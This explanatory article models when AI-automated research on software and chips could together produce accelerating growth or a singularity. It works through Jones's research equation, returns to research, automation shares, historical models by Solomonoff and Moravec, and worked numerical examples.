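# Joint hardware and software singularities: when research on chips and algorithms accelerates together

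## What it means for AI progress to feed on itself

A joint hardware and software singularity is a hypothetical episode in which AI systems do much of the research on both AI software and the chips that run it, and progress on each keeps speeding up progress on both. Much of the writing on runaway AI progress considers only software and assumes a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) argues that better software and better chips could together sustain acceleration even if neither could alone, provided the combined feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The argument uses a few quantities and one equation, which are easiest to learn with a single technology.

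Suppose an accounting firm rents one chip to run an AI system that checks 100 invoices an hour. Three changes could each double that number. A programmer could improve the software so that each invoice needs half as much calculation. Software here means algorithms, data, training methods and everything else that gets more AI work out of a given amount of computing. A chip company could improve hardware quality by releasing a chip that does twice the calculation for the same money. Or the firm could rent a second chip. Better chips and more chips both raise the firm's compute, the computing power it has available for AI. Compute multiplied by the level of the software gives AI labour, the amount of work the AI supplies. With all three changes, the firm would check 800 invoices an hour.

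If AI designs chips or invents better training methods, its extra labour goes into improving the hardware and software that produced it, which creates a feedback loop.

AI systems also get smarter and faster, as well as cheaper to run. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure all these gains in copies. They count a capability gain as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They admit that this conversion involves a fair amount of guesswork. Some models skip it and track only efficiency. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out any growth in intelligence, so he reads it as something of a lower bound.

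### Good's argument, and the step it skips

The idea that AI progress could feed on itself goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

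Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He gave a reason to expect a loop, but not any particular speed. The second machine might be 50% better than the first, the third only 5% better than the second, and the gains might dwindle to nothing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, took this to be the central issue and called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. If that number is below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes.

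Although the pile fed on itself the whole time, its growth never accelerated. The last doubling took two minutes, just like the first, so the growth was exponential. Accelerating growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, uses a numerical example to show when growth accelerates. A system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Later it has 400 units of input, and growing by 1% takes 4 new units. If output has also doubled, to 40, a tenth of it supplies those 4 units and growth stays at 1%. If output has instead quadrupled, to 80, inputs grow by 2%. If output quadruples again when inputs next double, the system has 800 units of input and 320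 of output, and inputs grow by 4%.

Human population once grew like this. By Forethought's rounded figures, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers and more people finding better ways to farm, so the food supply more than doubled when the population doubled.

### The research equation

Whether AI research is like the pile or like the historical population depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists have a standard way of writing this down, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the form Ord uses, it is

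$$\dot{A} = \delta\, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of some technology, $\dot{A}$ is how much it improves per unit of time, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive a researcher is. The equation's behaviour depends mostly on the other two letters.

Lambda ($\lambda$) accounts for duplicated effort. If researchers never got in each other's way, doubling their number would double progress, and $\lambda$ would be 1. In practice, people run the same experiments and wait for each other's results, so $\lambda$ is usually lower. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 as their middle value for AI software, which means that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the effective research input by only about half.

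Beta ($\beta$) stands for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is clearest after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the percentage growth that a given team can achieve, so the growth rate keeps falling if the team stays the same size. Jones attributes technology's continued growth to growth in the number of people.

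The ratio of the two, $r = \lambda/\beta$, is the returns to research. It is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles (when $\lambda$ is below 1, this reading assumes that effort grows at a steady rate). To keep the technology's growth rate constant through one doubling, the research workforce must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. That means 41% more researchers if $r$ is 2, twice as many if $r$ is 1, and four times as many if $r$ is one half. Software and hardware quality each have their own value, $r_S$ and $r_H$.

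### Putting AI in the researchers' place

So far $L$ has been people, and a better algorithm does not create more people. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on software, and that compute, $C$, stays fixed. Then research labour is compute times software, $L = CA$, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

A doubling of software now has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the rate by $2^{\lambda}$, and it uses up the easier ideas, which divides the rate by $2^{\beta}$. When $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, so that $r$ is above 1, the first effect wins and progress accelerates. When the two are equal, progress stays exponential. When $\beta$ is larger, progress slows. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last one. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for the whole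 exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$. The threshold is 1 on his definition as well, but other values do not carry over.)

Automation loosens the requirement. Davidson and Houlden note that in 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that technology could reach infinity in finite time if $\beta$ were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Once AI labour rises with the technology, $\beta$ only has to be smaller than $\lambda$, so ideas can keep getting harder to find as long as they don't get harder too fast.

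Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through all three cases with a toy model. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The cases differ only in how many papers the next doubling takes. The values of $r$ below follow from the equation with $\lambda = 1$.

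| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 0.63 |
| Steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | about 1.7 |

In the slowing case, the third doubling needs 18 papers from four researchers, which takes four and a half months. In the accelerating case, it needs four and a half papers from the same four researchers, which takes about five weeks. Research gets harder in both cases. By the end of month eight, the slowing system has doubled twice and the steady one four times. The accelerating one has, in theory, doubled infinitely many times, because its shrinking doubling times of 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on add up to exactly 8 months.

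The steady case seems like a coincidence, since $r$ would have to be exactly 1. Forethought notes that it might still happen if people tightened restrictions whenever progress seemed too fast and loosened them whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Whether $r$ is above 1 determines whether successive doublings get shorter or longer, but not how fast progress is at the start. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, Forethought calculates that the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If $r$ is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. It might be hard to tell the two cases apart during the first two months.

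### When AI does only part of the research

All of this assumed that AI did all the research. The automation share, $f$, is the fraction of a field's research tasks that AI does, with $f_S$ for software and $f_H$ for hardware. If research on chips consisted of ten equally important tasks and AI did four of them, $f_H$ would be 0.4. The share is measured in tasks, not hours or lines of code, so if AI writes all the code but people decide which experiments are worth running, the research is only partly automated.

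The share of research tasks that AI automates matters because only those tasks get more labour when AI improves. A common simplification is that doubling the labour on a fraction $f$ of the tasks multiplies total research effort by $2^{f}$. Under that assumption, a single loop accelerates only if $f \times r$ is above 1. A technology with $r$ at 1.5 would need AI to do more than two thirds of the research tasks, and one with $r$ at 0.9 could not accelerate alone even at full automation. The second technology may still contribute to a joint singularity, because two loops can accelerate together even when one of them could not do so alone. The simplification assumes that abundant AI work on some tasks can make up for scarce human work on the rest. If the human tasks are a real bottleneck, it overstates what partial automation can do.

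### What "singularity" means

In a model, a singularity occurs when a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, like month eight in the toy example. Every accelerating path in Jones's equation with AI labour ends this way, but that is partly an artefact of the equation. Ord shows that if the improvement per unit of time is proportional to $A \log A$, rather than to a power of $A$ above 1, growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. The doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. Acceleration therefore does not guarantee a singularity, which would also require the time for one trip around the loop to shrink towards zero.

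The best-known singularity of this type was predicted for November 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to twenty-four estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) explains that the fitted equation made population growth proportional to population raised to the power $1+k$, with $k$ close to 1. The equation for automated research has the same form, with $\lambda-\beta$ in place of $k$. The population equation predicts an infinite number of people on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

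The curve itself was serious, and according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, it held up until the 1990s. After that it was badly wrong, predicting that population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Von Foerster probably would not have minded. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper's discussion as tongue-in-cheek and says that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to curb growth first.

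People who model AI progress treat their infinities in much the same way. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal one. They claim that the curve might fit for a while before a limit takes over, and that growth near the end of that period is so fast that even a brief fit could cover an enormous range of capabilities. The population curve is a reason for caution, because fitting well for three decades after publication did not guarantee that it would fit in the fourth.

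Davidson and Houlden model the limit by setting a ceiling on how good software can get and subtracting a fixed amount from $r$ at each doubling, so that $r$ reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration stops earlier, when $r$ falls below 1. If $r$ starts at 2, progress speeds up for the first half of the doublings to the ceiling and slows down for the second half.

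## Which feedback loops to count: software, chip design, chip production and investment

The accounting firm could double its AI labour with better software, a better chip or a second chip. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop for each option. Each loop starts once AI does the work of improving software, designing chips or producing them.

In the software loop, AI takes over the work of the technical staff at a company like OpenAI. Each software improvement it finds gets more AI labour out of the same chips, and the extra labour goes into finding the next one.

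In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that people now do at Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes machines that TSMC uses). Existing factories then produce chips that each do more calculation. AI companies use those chips to train and run better systems, which then do the research for the next chips. Ord lists two versions of this loop. AI could improve chip designs for the current manufacturing process, or it could invent new tools and processes for making faster chips. The first version should produce better chips sooner when the new design needs no changes to the factory.

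In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials and build and run factories to make more chips. The extra chips support more and better AI, which designs better robots. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, but factories can keep building copies of the same things. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design makes output more than double. Raw materials are the exception because they might take more and more work to extract, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

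The three feedback loops could combine in seven ways. Forethought considers three of these combinations especially plausible because the loops would probably start in a certain order and then keep running. The software loop alone could cause a "software intelligence explosion", software and chip technology together could cause an "AI-technology" explosion, and all three loops, including chip production, could cause a "full-stack" explosion. Software would probably come first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate their own data on how to do it. Chip technology would probably come second. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but experienced researchers teach much of it to apprentices in person, and the experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production would probably come last because it needs advanced robots, which have been slow to arrive. Forethought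 thinks acceleration becomes more likely with each added loop.

Who would be involved also depends on which loops are included. Forethought expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. An AI-technology explosion would also need the countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion might give a larger role to China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

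### The economic loop

AI could help pay for software research, chip design and chip production through an economic feedback loop. AI raises output, people invest part of the extra income in chips and other capital, and the new capital increases both output and research.

Ordinary economies already have a loop like this, in which higher output allows more saving, and the savings buy machines that raise output again. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that diminishing returns to capital keep this loop from producing explosive growth. A second laptop doesn't do much for an accountant, but a chip that runs an AI accountant is more like a second accountant. Once AI can do the work, investment therefore buys labour as well as tools, and some of that labour can do research.

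Davidson and colleagues therefore count both a technological channel, in which research sectors improve each other, and an economic channel, in which higher output pays for more research. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an older growth model with a similar structure. In this model, people reinvest a fixed share of output in capital and use some of the capital for research. Output can reach infinity in finite time even if the population is constant and neither capital nor past innovation could cause this alone.

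The economic loop has to include much more than chips. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* models the transition to AI that can do nearly all cognitive work. In its model, even infinite cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. If the extra income went only into chips, the loop would weaken as the rest of the economy ran short of buildings and machines.

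### What each scenario holds fixed

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the term "software-only singularity" from Davidson's earlier work, where it means growth towards infinity on a fixed stock of compute. The hardware-only and joint scenarios differ in what stays fixed.

| Scenario | What AI research improves | What stays fixed | Forethought's equivalent |
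|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Software | The quality and number of chips | Software explosion |
| Hardware-only | Hardware quality | Software | None |
| Joint | Software and hardware quality | Neither technology | AI-technology explosion, or full-stack if AI also makes the chips |

For the hardware-only and joint scenarios, a modeller must also choose whether the chip budget stays constant or rises with output. With a constant budget, compute still grows as companies replace old chips with better ones. A rising budget adds the economic loop. If a model produces a joint singularity only with a rising budget, it supports a weaker claim about research than if it produces one with a constant budget, because some of the acceleration comes from spending.

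### The hardware-only scenario, from 1985

Equations for the hardware-only scenario existed by 1985. Ord gives a simplified version in which AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year, and computing power becomes infinite after four years.

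The original is more complicated, and it makes the role of spending clearer. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from computing costs that halved every four years. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, he expected costs to halve every two years. He wrote this as two equations:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = k\,c$$

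Here $c$ is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and starts at 1. The computing power a dollar buys is $x$, and $R$ is yearly spending on AI computers. The constant $k$ is set so that a community of size 1 doubles $x$ every four years. The first equation describes buying computers, and the second describes improving them.

If $R$ is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and the model reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Spending a hundred times less therefore delays the singularity by 17 years but doesn't prevent it. With no spending at all, nobody buys the better chips for the AI researchers to use, so $c$ stays at 1 and costs keep halving every four years forever.

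Solomonoff also guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 of them would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later, around 2036. He thought infinity was "a bit high" but that a hundredfold growth of the scientific community was very likely. These dates depended on somebody first working out how to make a machine think as well as a person, which he considered the hard part.

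His second equation makes the improvement rate depend only on the number of researchers, no matter how advanced computers already are, which is very optimistic. In Jones's equation, that means $\lambda$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, so researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. But Ord points out that Moore's law has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going. Solomonoff's model helps explain how the loop works, but it can't show whether real chip research would accelerate.

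The roboticist Hans Moravec examined how much the result depends on these optimistic assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed and that computers produce all the new knowledge. Like Solomonoff, he got a singularity. He then called this "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker assumptions.

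In one case, the power of each computer rises only in proportion to knowledge. If the number of computers is constant, growth is only exponential, with no singularity. The same is true if the number of computers rises in proportion to knowledge but the power of each is constant. If both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, which produces a singularity. So on the same assumptions about research, whether there is a singularity depends on whether "hardware" includes more computers as well as better ones.

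Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that any power above 1, not just the square, gives a singularity. With a power of 1.1, the singularity takes ten times as long to arrive as with a power of 2, and with 1.01 it takes a hundred times as long. A small extra feedback loop can therefore turn exponential growth into a singularity mathematically while making little difference for a very long time.

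### Why attention moved to software

Recent work mostly focuses on the software loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons. AI is rapidly getting better at AI research, which makes it better at producing software advances in particular. Companies can also use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

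These are good reasons to expect the software loop to start first, but less convincing reasons to leave out chips. Chan and colleagues define hardware advances as improvements in either the quality or the quantity of chips. New factories take years to build, but this mainly delays increases in quantity, because existing factories can make a better chip design much sooner. Forethought puts the delay for chip technology at many months. That is slow compared with software, but it might be fast enough to matter if the software loop is slightly too weak to accelerate alone.

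Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps to design chips, and that AI-driven hardware improvements could make an intelligence explosion "all the more likely". Forethought goes further and says that intelligence explosions involving chips have received too little analysis.

### What more compute does for software research

Chips also affect the software loop directly, because software research uses a lot of compute. Extra compute can speed up this research in at least three ways, and models differ in which ones they include.

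A company can use the extra compute to run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate how many the existing chips could support. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than today's systems. On the same assumption, doubling the chips would double the number of AI researchers.

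Compute can also go into experiments. Researchers with an idea for a better training method have to test it, usually by training a small model. Twenty million researchers sharing today's experiment compute would spend much of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. If experiments do have to grow this way, chips would contribute something that software can't replace. However, nobody knows yet whether they do, since researchers can already extrapolate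 some results from very small tests.

The third use is training larger models, which could give a company better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

Davidson and colleagues multiply compute by the software level to get AI labour, so in that part of their model extra chips work like extra researchers. Solomonoff's machines also work like extra researchers. Forethought's chip technology loop includes both training and running AI on the better chips. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also includes both. It estimates when somebody could first train an AI able to do all cognitive tasks and how many copies the world's chips could then run. The report gives an example of why both matter. An AI might be able to do half of all cognitive tasks, but with only enough compute to run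 one copy, it couldn't replace everyone who does those tasks. Whitfill and Wu's model centres on experiments. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists training compute, the compute for running models, and experiments as separate possible bottlenecks, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

A model that includes all three uses has to divide the compute between them. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't train a larger AI model at the same time, so a company that doubles its chips can't double its researchers and also quadruple its experiments. Little public data exists on the actual split. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

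### Two ways to miscount

With this many loops, it is easy to credit a gain to the wrong one, and a common mistake is to count chip purchases as chip research. Suppose cumulative research effort on chips doubles while AI companies' compute grows eightfold, because a dollar buys twice as much computing and the companies spend four times as many dollars. Hardware quality has doubled once, so $r_H$ is 1. Crediting the whole eightfold increase to research would count three doublings and wrongly give an $r_H$ of 3.

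This mistake could change the conclusion about whether the hardware loop can accelerate alone, which requires $f_H \times r_H$ to be above 1. If AI does 40% of the research tasks, the correct value is 0.4, but the mistaken one is 1.2. The fourfold increase in spending should be counted in the economic loop, and only to the extent that AI generated the income or attracted the investment. If a government paid for the chips out of ordinary taxes, there would be more compute but no feedback.

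The other mistake is to count one gain in both loops. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper computing, and the rest from better software and other causes. If the price of a task falls eightfold while the price of computing halves, and only the software otherwise changes, then software improved fourfold. A modeller who counts the full eightfold fall as software progress, and the cheaper computing again as hardware progress, gets a sixteenfold gain instead of an eightfold one.

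Double counting is harder to avoid when software improvements depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Compute and software have grown together in recent years, so some apparent software progress may have happened only because there were more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make estimates of $r_S$ too high for a world with a fixed stock of compute. In a joint scenario the stock does grow, so the same gains could occur. But a model that counts them in $r_S$ can't also count them as a benefit of having more chips.

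## When two loops accelerate although neither does alone

Suppose AI does all the research on software, and each doubling of software still takes a little longer than the last. Suppose the same is true of chips. If the two kinds of research did not affect each other, both would keep slowing down. But chip researchers can use the better software, and software researchers can use the better chips. Each loop therefore gets help from the other, which can be enough to make both accelerate.

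Davidson and colleagues model this as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The smallest network that shows the effect has two technologies.

### Two technologies that help each other

Call the level of software $S$ and the level of hardware quality $H$. Their percentage growth rates, $g_S$ and $g_H$, are

$$g_S = k_S\,\frac{H^{p_S}}{S^{d_S}} \qquad\qquad g_H = k_H\,\frac{S^{p_H}}{H^{d_H}}$$

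The two $k$s are constants. The letter $d$ stands for diminishing returns, so doubling software divides software's own growth rate by $2^{d_S}$. The letter $p$ stands for spillover from the other technology, so doubling hardware quality multiplies software's growth rate by $2^{p_S}$.

Software's growth rate stays constant when these two effects cancel, which happens when $p_S\,g_H = d_S\,g_S$. If $d_S$ is 0.3 and $p_S$ is 0.7, they cancel when hardware grows about 43% as fast as software. If hardware grows faster than that, software accelerates.

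The same reasoning works for hardware, whose growth rate stays constant when $p_H\,g_S = d_H\,g_H$. If $d_H$ is 0.4 and $p_H$ is 0.6, hardware can grow up to 1.5 times as fast as software before it starts to slow down. So with these numbers, both technologies accelerate whenever hardware is growing between 0.43 and 1.5 times as fast as software. In symbols, both accelerate when

$$\frac{d_S}{p_S} < \frac{g_H}{g_S} < \frac{p_H}{d_H}$$

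Some ratio can satisfy this only if the number on the left is smaller than the number on the right, which means that

$$p_S\,p_H > d_S\,d_H$$

Under the product condition, the technologies can accelerate together if the product of the two spillovers is larger than the product of the two diminishing-returns terms. In the example, the first product is 0.42 and the second is 0.12, so the condition is met.

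The spillovers multiply because each acts on the result of the other. Better software speeds up chip research, and the better chips then speed up software research. A strong spillover in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, but not for a missing one. If software does nothing for chip research, $p_H$ is zero and so is the product, even if chips help software research.

The ratio of the two growth rates doesn't have to start in the right range. If software is growing too fast relative to hardware, software slows down and hardware speeds up until the ratio is in the range. The product condition assumes that both $d$s are positive, so that neither technology would accelerate alone. If both were negative, each technology would accelerate by itself, but the product of the $d$s would still be positive, so two technologies with weak spillovers could fail the test.

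### The sum condition

So far the spillovers could have any size. If AI does all the research, its labour determines them. In slides for an earlier version of the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, define AI labour as software times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. With a constant number of chips, and old chips promptly replaced by better ones, AI labour is proportional to $S \times H$. If each field also gets a constant share of that labour, Jones's research equation gives

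$$g_S = \delta_S\,\frac{(SH)^{\lambda_S}}{S^{\beta_S}} \qquad\qquad g_H = \delta_H\,\frac{(SH)^{\lambda_H}}{H^{\beta_H}}$$

Suppose AI labour grows by 10% a year. Software then grows at a constant rate of $r_S$ times 10%, because at that rate the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The same applies to hardware quality with $r_H$. If $r_S$ is 0.7 and $r_H$ is 0.6, software grows by 7% a year and hardware quality by 6%. AI labour is the product of the two, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs, 13%. This is faster than the 10% needed to keep research at a constant pace, so both technologies accelerate.

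If $r_S$ is 0.4 and $r_H$ is 0.5, the same 10% growth in labour supports only 4% growth in software and 5% in hardware. That gives back 9%, which isn't enough, and progress slows down. In general, the two loops accelerate together if

$$r_S + r_H > 1$$

Forethought states the same rule in words, which is to add up the $r$ values of all the loops and check whether the total is above 1.

The sum condition looks quite different from the product condition, but they are the same. As in the software-only case, a doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by $2^{\lambda_S}$ and divides it by $2^{\beta_S}$, so the diminishing returns left over are $d_S = \beta_S - \lambda_S$. A doubling of hardware quality creates as much extra labour but uses up no software ideas, so the spillover $p_S$ is just $\lambda_S$. The hardware terms work the same way, and the product condition becomes

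$$\lambda_S\,\lambda_H > (\beta_S - \lambda_S)(\beta_H - \lambda_H)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives $\beta_S\beta_H - \beta_S\lambda_H - \lambda_S\beta_H + \lambda_S\lambda_H$. The term $\lambda_S\lambda_H$ is now on both sides and cancels, leaving

$$\lambda_S\,\beta_H + \lambda_H\,\beta_S > \beta_S\,\beta_H$$

Dividing this by $\beta_S\beta_H$ gives $r_S + r_H > 1$. When each $r$ is below 1, each $\beta$ exceeds its $\lambda$, so both diminishing-returns terms are positive, as the product condition requires.

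Adding the two $r$ values works only because the same AI labour helps both fields, even though the sum makes the loops look like separate contributions. If a chip company kept its best chips away from everyone doing software research, hardware progress would not spill over into software, and adding the values would be a mistake.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real values. Suppose $r_S$ is 0.7, $r_H$ is 0.6, both $\beta$s are 1, and progress starts at 50% a year, compounded continuously. A technology that kept growing at this rate would double about every 17 months.

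If AI improves only software, the growth rate $g$ falls as ideas get harder to find. It follows $dg/dt = -0.3\,g^2$, so $1/g$ rises by 0.3 a year. At that pace, $1/g$ goes from 2 to 4 in about 6.7 years, which means the growth rate halves from 50% to 25%. If AI improves only hardware, $1/g$ rises by 0.4 a year, and the growth rate halves in 5 years.

If AI improves both software and hardware, AI labour grows at the combined rate, $G = g_S + g_H$. Suppose $G$ also starts at 50%, with 27.5% from software and 22.5% from hardware, the ratio that stays fixed as both rates change. Then $dG/dt = 0.15\,G^2$, so $1/G$ falls by 0.15 a year. The growth rate doubles to 100% after about 6.7 years, by which time AI labour has grown about a hundredfold. After about 13.3 years, $1/G$ reaches zero and the growth rate in the model becomes infinite.

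| | $r_S = 0.7$, $r_H = 0.6$ | $r_S = 0.4$, $r_H = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Growth rate halves in 6.7 years | Halves in 3.3 years |
| Hardware alone | Halves in 5 years | Halves in 4 years |
| Both together | Doubles in 6.7 years | Halves in 40 years |

In the second column, the two loops together are still too weak to accelerate, but they help each other enough that the growth rate takes forty years to halve instead of about four. AI labour doubles twenty times in those forty years, growing about a million-fold, so even a failed joint singularity could change the world a great deal.

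The accelerating case would also be hard to recognise at first. The combined growth rate is 54% after one year, 200% after ten and 500% after twelve. The first doubling of AI labour takes about 16 months, and each later one is about 10% shorter than the one before. Someone who measured only the first two or three doublings might reasonably conclude that growth was exponential.

Software progress could slow down before it accelerates. Suppose software starts out growing 50% a year but hardware only 10%, because chip companies adopted AI later. Hardware is growing too slowly to sustain software's growth rate, which falls to about 45% over the first three years. Meanwhile, better software speeds up chip research. Once hardware is growing three sevenths as fast as software, software starts to accelerate too. A slowdown in software progress would therefore be weak evidence against a joint singularity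 if chip research was speeding up at the same time.

If both fields started out twice as productive, everything in the example would happen in half the time, but the sum would still be 1.3.

Proving that equations like these reach infinity at a finite date can be tricky. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) describes an error in a proof he published with Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2019 for a related example. The economist Phil Trammell noticed the error and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025, Jones asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a simpler proof, and he wrote that he wished he had come up with ChatGPT's answer himself.

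### Partial automation

If people still do some of the research, each $r$ counts only in proportion to its field's automation share, as it does for a single loop. The condition becomes

$$f_S\,r_S + f_H\,r_H > 1$$

With the $r$ values from the example, suppose AI does all the software research. If it also does 40% of the chip research, the sum is 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94, and growth slows. If it does 60% of the chip research, the sum is 0.7 + 0.36 = 1.06, and growth accelerates. The sum reaches the threshold of 1 when AI does 50% of the chip research.

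The larger $r_H$ is, the less automation the chip industry needs. In their slides, Davidson and colleagues assume $r_H = 5$, in which case automating just over 6% of chip research would be enough.

But if neither loop can accelerate alone, they can accelerate together only if research in both fields is at least partly automated. If people do all the chip research, $f_H$ is zero, so the hardware term is zero even if $r_H$ is 100. People might still invent better chips every year, and software researchers would benefit from them, but better software would not speed up the chip research.

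Likewise, if AI did all the chip research but none of the software research, better chips would add AI labour only to chip research, so the chip loop would have to accelerate on its own. In the example it can't, because $r_H$ is 0.6.

Like the single-loop condition, this one assumes that the human tasks don't become a bottleneck. It also leaves out AI's effects on the wider economy, which would add terms to the sum.

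### More than two technologies

With more technologies, it gets hard to follow every route by which one might help another. Davidson and colleagues handle this with a feedback matrix, a table that lists the effect of every technology on every other one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the result. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in one technology rises when the level of another rises by 1%. For the worked example, the matrix is

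| | Software rises by 1% | Hardware quality rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in software | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Yearly improvement in hardware quality | +0.6% | +0.6% |

Suppose software rises by 7% and hardware quality by 6%. Software's yearly improvement then rises by 0.7 times 13%, which is 9.1%, and hardware's rises by 0.6 times 13%, which is 7.8%. Both are 1.3 times the original rises. This shared multiplier is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and the largest one here. Because it is above 1, the yearly improvement in each technology grows by a larger percentage than the technology itself, so the percentage growth rates go up. With $r$ values of 0.4 and 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9 and the growth rates go down.

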